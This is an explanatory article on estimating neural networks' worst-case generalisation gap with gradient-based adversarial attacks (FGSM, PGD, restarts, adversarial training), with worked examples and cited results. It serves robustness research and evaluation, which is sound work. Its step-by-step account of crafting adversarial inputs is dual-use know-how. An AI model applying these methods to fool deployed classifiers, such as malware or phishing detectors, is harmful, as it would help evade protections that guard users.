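# Gradient ascent on inputs as an estimate of a neural network's worst-case generalisation gap

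## What is a worst-case generalisation gap?

A neural network can classify ordinary images almost perfectly and still fail when those images are changed too slightly for a person to see. The worst-case generalisation gap measures this weakness. It is the network's loss on new data when every input has undergone the most harmful change from some allowed set, minus its loss on the unmodified training data. The gap is usually infeasible to compute exactly, so researchers estimate it using gradient ascent on the inputs. They hold the trained network fixed, change each input step by step in the direction that raises the loss, and report the highest loss they find.

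### A fixed network and a changing input

An image classifier takes in x, a list of pixel brightnesses, and returns a probability for each possible label. These probabilities depend on the network's weights, θ. The loss L(x, y) measures how badly the output for x fits the correct label y. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.03 gives 3.5.

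Training adjusts θ to reduce the average loss on a training set. A low training loss might only reflect memorisation, so developers also measure the loss on test data, which come from the same source but are not used in training. The average test loss is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss over the distribution of inputs and labels.

After training, the weights θ are fixed and the network is a function of its input x. Training used the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. The gradient with respect to the input has one entry per pixel, and backpropagation computes it efficiently too. In *Lecture 11*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) compare training, which minimises the loss over θ for fixed data, with an attack, which fixes θ and maximises the loss over δ, a change added to the input.

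That maximum means little without a limit on δ, because if δ turns a 3 into a 7, a good classifier should have a high loss on the label "3". The set of allowed changes is called the perturbation set, S. Most work defines S by a distance and a budget ε, the size of the largest allowed change. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

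ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets allow quite different changes. In a greyscale image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lets every pixel move by 0.1 at once, a change with an ℓ2 length of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. An ℓ2 budget of 2.8 allows that change too, but it also allows seven pixels to flip from black to white while the rest stay the same.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an early argument for the ℓ∞ version. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not change its answer when every pixel moves by less than that. In practice budgets are often larger. The same paper used ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, on the grounds that each pixel is essentially ink or no ink and people can still read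 the result. S therefore reflects a human judgement about which changes should not matter, which ordinary variation in the data does not determine. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, similarly says that a robustness guarantee may need a threat model (a statement of what an adversary can change) that natural distribution shift does not imply.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixels, to explain how such small changes can do damage. If each of the 784 pixels moves by ε in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, the effects add up and the output shifts by 784 × ε × m, where m is the average size of a weight. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical shift is √784 = 28 times smaller.

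### The worst-case loss is an average

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their work around this quantity:

worst-case loss = E[ max over δ in S of L(x + δ, y) ]

Here E stands for the average over data points drawn from the distribution. The quantity averaged is the highest loss that any allowed change to a data point can produce, and the change that produces it is chosen separately for each point.

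The name slightly overstates what the formula measures, because the formula averages many local maxima, each the highest loss within a small neighbourhood, instead of taking the highest loss over all inputs. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define the worst-case risk as the highest loss on any input the distribution can produce, and treat the average of local maxima as a more tractable proxy. The proxy can't be higher than the worst-case risk, because their neighbourhoods contain only inputs the distribution can produce. But it can be much lower. Suppose 999 test points have a highest nearby loss of 0.1 and one has a highest nearby loss of 50. The formula then gives a worst-case loss of about 0.15, which looks excellent. A network can also do well near every test point but fail on an unusual photograph that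 resembles none of them. Another variant lets the data distribution shift as a whole, instead of limiting each point separately.

### Several things called a gap

Papers use "generalisation gap" for several different quantities. In *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2020), it is training accuracy minus test accuracy, both measured without an attack. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) takes the same difference for accuracy under attack and calls it the robust generalization gap. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) compares two models, one trained to be robust and one trained normally. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) describe a gap in the amount of data that robust and standard learning require. The meaning of "generalisation error"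 also varies. In *S2O* (2026) it is the difference between the empirical and the expected loss, while in *Ignition Phase* (2025) it is the expected loss itself.

To avoid confusion, this section uses fixed terms for the losses and for four differences between losses. The clean loss is the average loss on unmodified inputs. The found loss is the highest loss a particular search reached on each data point, averaged over the data.

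| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Ordinary generalisation gap | Clean loss on new data − clean loss on training data |
| Robust generalisation gap | Worst-case loss on new data − worst-case loss on training data |
| Worst-case generalisation gap | Worst-case loss on new data − clean loss on training data |
| Search shortfall | Worst-case loss − found loss, on the same data |

The worst-case generalisation gap subtracts the clean training loss rather than the worst-case training loss. Subtracting the worst-case training loss gives the robust generalisation gap, which can be zero for a useless network. If small changes push the loss to 3.0 on both training data and new data, the robust gap is zero even though the network performs badly on both. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) makes the more general point that a gap is only a difference between two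 risks, so a small gap does not show that the risks themselves are small. Ordinary training reduces the clean training loss, and the worst-case generalisation gap measures how far that loss can understate the worst-case loss on new data. The robust gap is still useful for the narrower purpose of checking whether robustness on training data carries over to test data, since robust error can be low on the former and high on the latter, as *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes.

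Search also affects the two gaps differently. *Adaptive Causal Alignment* defines a separate robust gap for each attack and by default reports the one from a ten-step gradient search. That gap is the difference between two search results, one on training data and one on new data. Their shortfalls partly cancel, so the reported gap can be too high or too low. The worst-case generalisation gap has only one such shortfall, so the direction of the error is known.

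### The gap in three parts

Write C_train and C_new for the clean loss on training and new data, F_new for the found loss on new data, and W_new for the worst-case loss on new data. Adding and subtracting C_new and F_new gives

W_new − C_train = (C_new − C_train) + (F_new − C_new) + (W_new − F_new)

The worst-case generalisation gap is the sum of the ordinary generalisation gap, the rise in loss that the search produced, and the search shortfall. This follows from algebra and holds for any network, perturbation set and search.

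Anyone with the network and the data can measure the ordinary gap and the rise, but not the shortfall, because it contains W_new. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes even the worst-case error of a given network over an ℓ∞ ball as computationally intractable. The shortfall is never negative, though, because the search returns one allowed change for each data point, and the loss at that change cannot exceed the maximum over all allowed changes. Averaging over the points preserves this ordering.

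In an invented example, a two-class network has a clean training loss of 0.1 and is tested on three images. With two classes, a loss above 0.69 on an image means the network classified it wrongly.

| Test image | Clean loss | Found loss | True highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

The ordinary gap is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and the search raised the loss by 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, so a researcher who sees only the first two columns would estimate the worst-case generalisation gap at 1.0. The true gap is 2.1 − 0.1 = 2.0, which makes the shortfall 1.0. All of the shortfall comes from image B, where the search stopped at a loss of 0.5. The network still looked correct at that point, but another allowed change would have made it confidently wrong.

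The same sum works for error rates, which are averages of a loss that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* reports results for a small network trained on MNIST. In the last round of training, its error was 0.18% on training data (a running average taken while the weights were still changing) and 1.06% on test images. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which is gradient ascent on the loss with each step brought back into the perturbation set, raised the test error to 70.83% after 20 steps with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The ordinary gap is therefore 0.88 percentage points and the rise from the search is 69.77, so the worst-case gap on these images is at least 70.65 points, about 80 times the ordinary gap.

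The search here underestimates the worst-case error by at most 29.17 points, because error cannot exceed 100%. Cross-entropy loss has no maximum, so its shortfall cannot be bounded this way. A tighter limit requires a certificate, which is a proof that no allowed change can push the loss or error above a stated value. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* proves that, for a different MNIST network with a clean test error of 4.2%, no attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can cause the network to misclassify more than 35% of the test images. When a search and a certificate are applied to the same network, the true value lies between their results.

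Strictly, the found loss is a lower bound only for the test points that the search covered. A test set is a sample, and an unlucky one may contain more fragile images than the distribution as a whole. This hardly matters for an error of 70.83% on MNIST's 10,000 test images, where the standard error is about half a percentage point, but it would matter with a few dozen images. More test data reduces the sampling error but not the shortfall. Uesato and colleagues call the shortfall "obscurity" and stress that it biases the found loss downwards, whereas the ordinary test loss is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss.

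### The first adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within the perturbation set, so that the model gets it wrong. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the subject to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon after by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen edits to a spam email could fool a linear filter while leaving the message readable. Many other accounts date the subject to work on deep networks in 2013 and 2014.

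*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) uses gradient search to find such inputs. The search lowers a classifier's "malicious" score step by step and pulls the input back whenever it exceeds a maximum distance from the original. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, it altered a 3 until a linear classifier classified it as a 7. The practical application was malware in PDF files, where the classifiers counted keywords and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Adding five to ten keywords evaded a linear classifier almost every time.

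Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the effect in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They used a gradient-based optimiser to approximate the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, rather than the largest error within a fixed budget. One of their experiments shows the difference between ordinary and worst-case performance. A network trained on 30,000 MNIST digits had 0% error on its training data and 2% on test images. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 raised the test error to 2.2%, while changes of about the same average size, 0.062, found by the search raised it to 100%. Since error cannot exceed 100%, the search shortfall in error is zero for any budget large enough to cover the biggest of those changes.

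In *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter call adversarial noise a "needle in a haystack". This fits the noise result, because random sampling almost never finds a harmful change, even when one lies close to every test image.

A single adversarial example proves a failure, because anyone can run the network on it and check the answer, provided that people agree the correct label has not changed. Safety is a claim about every allowed change, so a search that finds no adversarial example does not prove it. Even if each of 784 pixels could take only two values, there would be 2^784 candidates, roughly a 1 followed by 236 zeros, and a gradient search looks at a few dozen or a few thousand of them. Mądry and colleagues, who are optimistic about PGD, acknowledge that their experiments do not rule out isolated maxima with much higher loss.

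The 2013 malware experiments contain an example of the mistake. The neural networks were vulnerable, but at first they seemed "much more robust" than the other classifiers. Biggio and colleagues found that the score was nearly flat around most of the malicious files, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled the search towards regions full of legitimate files, it started to find malicious files that evaded detection.

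Five years later Uesato and colleagues found the same kind of error on a larger scale. One published defence for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, kept 75% accuracy under the kind of attack its designers had used, but 0% under a stronger search. Weak testing is still a problem. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that flaws in how researchers test attacks can invalidate the robustness claims that rest on them. *Position* (2025), a critique of adversarial research on language models, describes progress on small perturbations as still slow and often held back by evaluations that lack rigour.

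## How does gradient ascent search for a harmful input?

The simplest gradient search takes one step, and PGD, the standard search, repeats that step many times.

### The fast gradient sign method

Write g for the input gradient and g₁, …, gₙ for its entries, the slopes of the loss for the n pixels. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

This linear approximation treats the slopes as constant across the whole perturbation set. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each pixel can move by up to ε whatever the other pixels do, so each term can reach its maximum separately. A pixel with a positive slope should rise by the full ε, and a pixel with a negative slope should fall by the full ε. The best change is therefore

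δ = ε · sign(g)

where sign(g) replaces each entry of g with +1, −1 or 0. The predicted rise in loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). A pixel with a tiny slope contributes little, but it still moves the full distance, because moving it takes nothing away from the other pixels.

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one gradient computation per image. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, it raised the error of a shallow classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%.

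An ℓ2 budget instead limits the combined change across all pixels, so pixels with larger gradients should change more. The best change is εg/‖g‖₂, which points along the gradient, and the predicted rise is ε‖g‖₂. Zhao uses Hölder's inequality to derive the general rule that, under an ℓp limit, the largest linear rise is ε times the ℓq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

### A linear example

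Take a classifier with three inputs and two labels, +1 and −1. Its score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, with weights (2, −1, 0.5), and it predicts +1 when the score is positive. For an input whose correct label is +1, the score is also the margin, which is how far the score is on the correct side of zero. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two labels, is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), so an input with a margin of 0.3 has a loss of about 0.55.

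The loss rises when the margin falls, so each input should move against the sign of its weight. With ε = 0.1, FGSM gives δ = (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1), and the margin changes by

2 × (−0.1) − 1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.35

This is 0.1 times 3.5, the sum of the absolute weights. The new margin is −0.05, so the label flips, and the loss rises to about 0.72.

No other allowed change raises the loss more, because the margin is exactly linear in the inputs and the loss always rises as the margin falls. The linear approximation slightly underestimates the new loss (it predicts 0.70) but still leads to the worst allowed input, so the search shortfall for such a model is zero. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied the method to a real model of this type, which separated handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

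Random noise of the same size raises the loss much less. If a coin flip decides whether each input moves by +0.1 or −0.1, the average change to each input is zero, so the average change in the margin is also zero. Only one of the eight equally likely combinations lowers the margin by more than 0.3 and flips the label. The average loss rises only from 0.554 to 0.561. Each additional input halves the chance that the coin flips match the gradient's sign on every input.

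### Curvature

In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input changes. Many networks use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through, so the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. A large step can therefore overshoot.

Suppose that moving one pixel by δ raises the loss by δ − 10δ², and the budget is 0.1. At δ = 0 the slope is 1, so FGSM moves the pixel by 0.1 and predicts a rise of 0.1. The actual rise is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. The largest possible rise is 0.025, at δ = 0.05. A search that takes steps of 0.025 and recomputes the slope after each step finds this maximum.

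Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, measured this effect on 42 pretrained image networks. For each correctly classified image, they compared the fall in margin predicted by the linear approximation with the actual fall after one step. Across 39,172 network-image pairs, the step never raised the margin, but in 93% of cases the margin fell by no more than predicted, and usually by less. The gradient at the original image therefore gives a good direction for the step but doesn't reliably predict how much the margin will fall.

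Recomputing the gradient makes the search much more effective. Mądry and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, with changes limited to 8 out of 255 brightness levels. Its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 32.7% under FGSM and to 3.5% under a 20-step search.

### Projected gradient descent, line by line

For one image x with label y and an ℓ∞ budget, PGD works as follows:

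1. Draw a random starting change δ, with each entry anywhere between −ε and ε.
2. Compute g, the gradient of L(x + δ, y) with respect to the input.
3. Add α · sign(g) to δ, where α is the step size.
4. Project δ back into the perturbation set: cut any entry above ε to ε, and raise any entry below −ε to −ε.
5. Clip the image to valid brightnesses: if a pixel of x + δ is below 0 or above 1, set it to 0 or 1 and adjust δ to match.
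6. Return to line 2 until the search has taken T steps.
7. Return to line 1 with a new random start, for R starts in all, and keep the change with the highest loss.

With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.025, if a pixel has already changed by 0.09, another step in the same direction would bring the change to 0.115, and the projection reduces it to 0.1. Clipping matters for pixels near black or white. For example, a pixel with brightness 0.95 can rise by at most 0.05, however large the budget. For an ℓ2 budget, line 3 steps along g/‖g‖₂, and line 4 shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer.

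Mądry and colleagues use the sign of the gradient because it makes the step size easier to choose. In the linear example, the gradient is the weight vector multiplied by −1/(1 + e^margin). At a margin of 10 that factor is about −1/22,000, so a step proportional to the gradient would hardly move the input, while a step that uses only the sign has the same length at any margin.

On line 7, some searches keep the best point they visited, and others compare only the final points of each run. Huang and colleagues compare final points but add the FGSM result to the candidates, so their long search never does worse than a single step. Selecting separately for each image also matters, because if the network gets one image wrong only in the first run and another only in the second, neither run alone counts both errors.

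### Step size, steps and restarts

A smaller step size α lets the search follow a curved loss more closely, but T steps can move each pixel by at most α × T. A pixel may need to move from −ε to +ε, so α × T should be at least 2ε. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used 20 steps of 0.25ε, which allows 5ε of movement, with three random starts. The average loss in those experiments, which used small greyscale images of clothing, levelled off before the last step.

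*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) reports the opposite problem, in which a longer search looked weaker than a shorter one. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked a small network that detects phishing links, with budgets of up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. Averaged over the budgets, accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM but 72.5% under PGD. Their PGD took ten steps of 0.01. Starting from the original input, it could move a feature by at most 0.1, a third of the largest budget, while FGSM used the full budget in one step. They varied the step size and confirmed that this setting had caused the anomaly.

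If the search keeps the best point it has visited, extra steps and restarts never lower the loss it finds. Mądry and colleagues report the following accuracies for an MNIST network they trained to resist PGD, with ε = 0.3 and a PGD step size of 0.01.

| Search | Gradient computations per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 40 | 93.2% |
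| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Forty steps of 0.01 cover a distance of 0.4, which is less than the 0.6 between the two edges of the budget. This may partly explain why 100 steps do better.

Running the search for more steps can find many more harmful inputs, but the gain varies widely between networks. Huang and colleagues ran PGD with 10 steps and then with 200, which took about 19 times as much computing time. Of the images that ViT-B/16 classified correctly before the search, 60.1% were still classified correctly after 10 steps, but only 8.4% after 200. For DINO ViT-S/16, the share fell by only 2.0 percentage points. Seventeen of the 42 networks lost at least 20 points.

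The 10-step survival rate did not predict the later fall (rank correlation −0.006). A better predictor was how much more ten steps had lowered the margin than one step had, relative to the fall that the linear approximation predicted (rank correlation 0.811). If a network's loss is curved enough for ten steps to do much better than one, 200 steps will probably do better still.

Restarts address a different weakness, which is that gradient ascent only climbs from where it starts. Even in a linear model, if there are three or more labels, the search may climb towards a wrong label it cannot reach within the budget when it could have reached another. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) reports a million trials on random three-label linear classifiers. PGD with two starts succeeded 96.16% of the time, whereas a search that targeted each wrong label in turn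 always found an error if one existed. More random starts raise the chance of success, but agreement between them does not prove that the search has found the worst case.

### Cycles

A fixed step size can also prevent the search from settling at a maximum. In the one-pixel example above, a search that starts at 0 with steps of 0.02 reaches 0.04, where the slope is still positive, and moves on to 0.06. There the slope is negative, so it returns to 0.04 and keeps alternating between the two points. The loss has risen by 0.024 at both, just short of the maximum of 0.025.

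Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that PGD often cycles in real networks when it fails to change the label. The cycles they saw lay on the boundary of the perturbation set. A typical cause is a maximum just outside the set. The projection keeps the search on the boundary, where its steps jump back and forth across the best boundary point.

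Once its starting point is chosen, PGD with a fixed step size is deterministic, and each step depends only on the current δ. If the search returns to an earlier δ, it will repeat the same sequence from then on. The program therefore stores a short numerical fingerprint (a hash) of each δ and stops when one recurs. It also stops as soon as the label changes, which several popular implementations of PGD don't do.

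Doldo and colleagues tested 12 networks that other researchers had trained to resist attacks, with a limit of 1,000 steps per image. Cycle detection did not change the measured accuracy of any network. On one ImageNet network, accuracy stayed at 58.15% while the total number of steps fell from 29.1 million to 2.7 million. Cycle detection saved up to 96% of the steps on some networks but less than 2% on two CIFAR-100 networks, where cycles rarely formed within the limit.

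The same argument applies to the loss the search finds, provided that the search keeps the highest loss it has visited, because repeating a closed cycle adds no new points. A cycle shows that this path will never succeed, but another start might, so Doldo and colleagues also tried using the saved steps for new random starts. On seven CIFAR networks, this lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points.

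Changing the step size during the search is another way to avoid cycles. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes one such method, Auto-PGD, which begins with steps of 2ε and adds momentum, so that each step also depends on earlier ones. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if too few recent steps (typically under 75%) raised the loss. Doldo and colleagues found that fixed-step PGD beat Auto-PGD on five of the seven networks and lost on the other two. They did not tune Auto-PGD, so this result supports using both methods more than it supports ranking one above the other.

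### The same search inside training

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. For each batch of training images, the program holds the weights fixed and searches for a harmful change to each image. It then holds the changed images fixed and updates the weights to lower the loss on them, using the original labels. The search for the next batch uses the new weights. Mądry and colleagues define the goal as choosing the θ with the lowest worst-case loss. The search handles the maximum inside that loss, and ordinary training handles the minimum over θ. They use one random start per image because each image gets a new start the next time it comes up.

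The weight update holds the worst input change fixed, even though that change depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem. If a single change gives the highest loss, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the ordinary gradient at that change. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, since PGD may miss the maximum and the loss isn't differentiable everywhere, but in their experiments the loss on the changed images fell steadily.

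They also claimed that the gradient at any maximum gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* gives a counterexample. When two changes to an input tie for the highest loss, an update that lowers the loss on one may raise it on the other, and the worst-case loss then goes up however small the update is.

Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM for the inner search and gave clean and changed images equal weight. A network trained this way had 17.9% error on FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% without adversarial training. Training on two types of random noise of the same size barely helped, with errors of 86.2% and 90.4%.

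However, those figures come from the same one-step search used in training, and a network can learn to defeat that search without becoming robust. One of Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 networks had 90.3% accuracy on clean images, 95.1% on FGSM examples and 0.0% under seven steps of PGD. This failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, can set in abruptly. *SORA* (2026) describes accuracy under PGD dropping to zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while accuracy under FGSM climbs.

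Curvature is a large part of the explanation. In one experiment in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022), the FGSM-trained network's loss ended up 100 times as curved as the PGD-trained network's, so the slope at the starting point poorly predicted the loss at the edge of the budget. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) reports a similar contrast on CIFAR-10, where training with one or two PGD steps left the loss very far from linear, while four or more steps kept it fairly close to linear.

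A flatter loss also makes the network easier to search. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) found that simple attacks come much closer to matching multi-step ones on adversarially trained networks. But more robust networks don't always have steadier gradients. Durgule trained one network with a budget of 0.1 and another with 0.2. The second was more robust, yet its gradient changed direction far more early in the search.

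Each extra search step adds a gradient computation, so with seven steps, every weight update needs eight gradient computations instead of one. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) compares methods that try to reduce this computation, for instance by reusing gradients across repeated passes over the same batch. Another option that needs little computation is adding a random start to FGSM, which, according to *SORA*, prevented catastrophic overfitting in some earlier work.

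Even with PGD, the protection depends on the budget and the search used in training. Durgule's network trained at ε = 0.1 had 73.0% accuracy at that budget but only 8.4% at ε = 0.2. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against seven-step PGD, and its accuracy was 50.0% against that attack and 45.8% against 20-step PGD.

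## Do similar results from many starting points show that the worst case has been found?

Random restarts also let a tester check the search. If every run on an image ends at a different loss, another run may well end higher. Runs that all end at nearly the same loss suggest, but don't prove, that the search has found the worst case and that more runs would be pointless. Mądry and colleagues used this kind of inference from similar losses in their case for PGD, and ran a large experiment to support it.

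### 100,000 starts per image

Madry et al. ran PGD on five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. For each image, they started from 100,000 random points in the ℓ∞ perturbation set and continued each run until the loss stopped rising. They did this for an ordinarily trained network and an adversarially trained one, for a total of two million runs.

For each image and network, the final losses formed a narrow cluster with no outliers. The adversarially trained networks had much lower final losses. In 20 runs per image that were examined more closely, the loss rose similarly from every start and levelled off after a few steps. The runs agreed most closely on CIFAR-10.

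The endpoints, however, were usually about as far apart as two random points in the perturbation set. The angle between two changes was close to 90°, as it usually is for random directions in a space with many dimensions. Along the straight line between two endpoints, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The runs had therefore reached many separate local maxima, which are points where no small allowed change raises the loss further. In a linear two-class model, by contrast, every run would end at the same corner of the perturbation set.

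Some of the changes even pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so a linear approximation there would have predicted a lower loss.

### The "universal" first-order adversary

A first-order attack uses only the loss and its gradient. Mądry and colleagues argue that if many runs from all over the perturbation set end at similar losses, another first-order attack probably won't find a much higher loss. If so, a network that withstands PGD will withstand every first-order attack, so they call PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. Since most optimisation in machine learning relies on gradients, they think such a network would resist the attacks people can currently run. They compare this to cryptography, where a system only has to resist attackers with limited computing power.

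They also tried other attacks on their PGD-trained networks. On MNIST, accuracy was 94.0% after 40 steps with a loss function designed by Carlini and Wagner, and 93.2% after 40 steps of ordinary PGD. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 46.8% after 30 steps with that loss and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD.

The conjecture is about the maxima that gradient methods can find, but the worst-case loss depends on the highest maximum, whether or not those methods can find it. Mądry and colleagues therefore allow that isolated higher maxima may exist. In his talk slides *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, Mądry goes further and infers from the clustering that the maxima found are "close to global ones", though he adds on a later slide that much better maxima could exist where first-order methods can't easily reach them.

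### A loss that clusters far below its maximum

A constructed example shows why clustering does not establish that the maxima are close to global. Suppose a change δ has 100 coordinates, each free to move between −1 and 1, and the loss is the sum over all coordinates of

ReLU(δᵢ) + 3 · ReLU(−δᵢ − 0.5)

where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Gradient ascent moves each coordinate according to where it starts:

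| Starting value | Probability | Slope | Final value | Loss added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between −0.5 and 0 | 0.25 | 0 | Unchanged | 0 |
| Between −1 and −0.5 | 0.25 | −3 | −1 | 1.5 |

Each coordinate adds an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.875, so the average run ends at 87.5. The standard deviation across runs is about 5.4, and the best of 100,000 runs is near 110. The true maximum is 150, with every coordinate at −1. A run reaches it only if all 100 coordinates start below −0.5, which has a probability of 0.25¹⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 10⁶⁰.

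A tester would see much the same pattern as Mądry and colleagues. The final losses form a narrow cluster, and the endpoints are far apart (about 12 units, compared with 8 for two random points in the set). Going from 1,000 to 100,000 restarts raises the best loss only from about 105 to 110, which still leaves a search shortfall of 40.

The runs cluster because each final loss is a sum of 100 independent outcomes, and the high and low ones largely balance out. The average and the maximum grow in proportion to the number of coordinates, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. The maximum is 11 standard deviations above the average with 100 coordinates and would be 32 above it with 784.

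The shortfall would be smaller without the flat stretch between −0.5 and 0, but it would still exist. If each coordinate instead adds δ when δ is positive and 1.5|δ| when δ is negative, runs cluster around 125 and the best of 100,000 reaches about 136, while the maximum is still 150.

This example only illustrates the logic. Its coordinates don't interact, so checking both ends of each coordinate's range separately gives the exact maximum. Pixels do interact in a real network, and the example doesn't show how often real networks behave this way.

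### What restarts can rule out

Random restarts estimate the share of starting points from which gradient ascent reaches a given loss. If 100,000 random starts never reach a loss above some value, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starting points lead above it. The test does not limit how high the loss could go from those points.

When an image has many pixels, a region can be wide and still fill only a tiny share of the perturbation set. For example, a region that covers 98% of the allowed range of each of 784 pixels fills 0.98⁷⁸⁴ of the set, or about one part in 7.6 million, so 100,000 random starts would have only a 1.3% chance of landing in it even once.

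Restarts can be misleading in one dimension too. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* describes a three-label linear classifier with a single input, for which PGD with two random starts finds the error only 25% of the time. This implies that about 13% of starting points lead to the error. The other 87% all lead to the same correctly classified point, so 24% of the time, ten runs would all reach that point and miss the error.

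### Restarts on real networks

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, used up to 10,000 restarts per image on MNIST networks, with a budget of 0.3. One network had been trained with logit squeezing, a proposed defence that keeps the raw output scores small. These are the accuracies on 1,000 test images:

| Search | Logit squeezing | Adversarial training |
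|---|---|---|
| 40 small steps, 1 start | 70.6% | 95.2% |
| 200 larger steps, 1 start | 39.0% | 92.7% |
| 200 larger steps, 10,000 starts | 5.0% | 88.0% |

For a related defence, clean logit pairing, they plotted the final losses of all 10,000 runs on individual images. They marked a loss of 2.3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.1 for the correct label. With ten labels, at least one wrong label must then be as probable as the correct one, or more so. On some images, only runs with a good starting point reached that loss. A tester who made a handful of runs on such an image could easily find that they all ended at similarly low losses.

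The adversarially trained network fits Mądry and colleagues' description much better, yet the extra restarts still lowered its accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. This drop could be compatible with narrow clusters of final losses. If an image's losses cluster around the point where the predicted label changes, a small increase is enough to turn a correct answer into an error. Some images may also have wider clusters than the five MNIST images in the original experiment, which are a very small sample.

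Restarts also make a difference on newer architectures. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that three random starts per input raised PGD's success rate on vision transformers and on CLIP models, which match images with text. The restarts did not change which of the paper's two attention designs was more robust. A few restarts may therefore be enough to rank two models even when they are too few to find the worst case for either.

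### Changing the search

Changing what the gradient search maximises is a more direct test of the "universal" conjecture. The search in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* targets each wrong label in turn and maximises that label's score minus the correct label's score. On four robust CIFAR-10 networks, extra restarts of ordinary PGD soon stopped helping, but one restart of the new search found more errors than hundreds of ordinary restarts.

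The improvement was small, though. On a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, ordinary PGD with 1,000 steps and 180 starts reduced accuracy to 44.51%, and the new search reduced it to 44.05% with the same amount of computation. On another research group's network, ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to 53.70% and the new search to 53.07%. On the MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, ordinary PGD did slightly better, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for the new search. So the conjecture was roughly right for these networks, even though restarts stopped helping before PGD had found every error.

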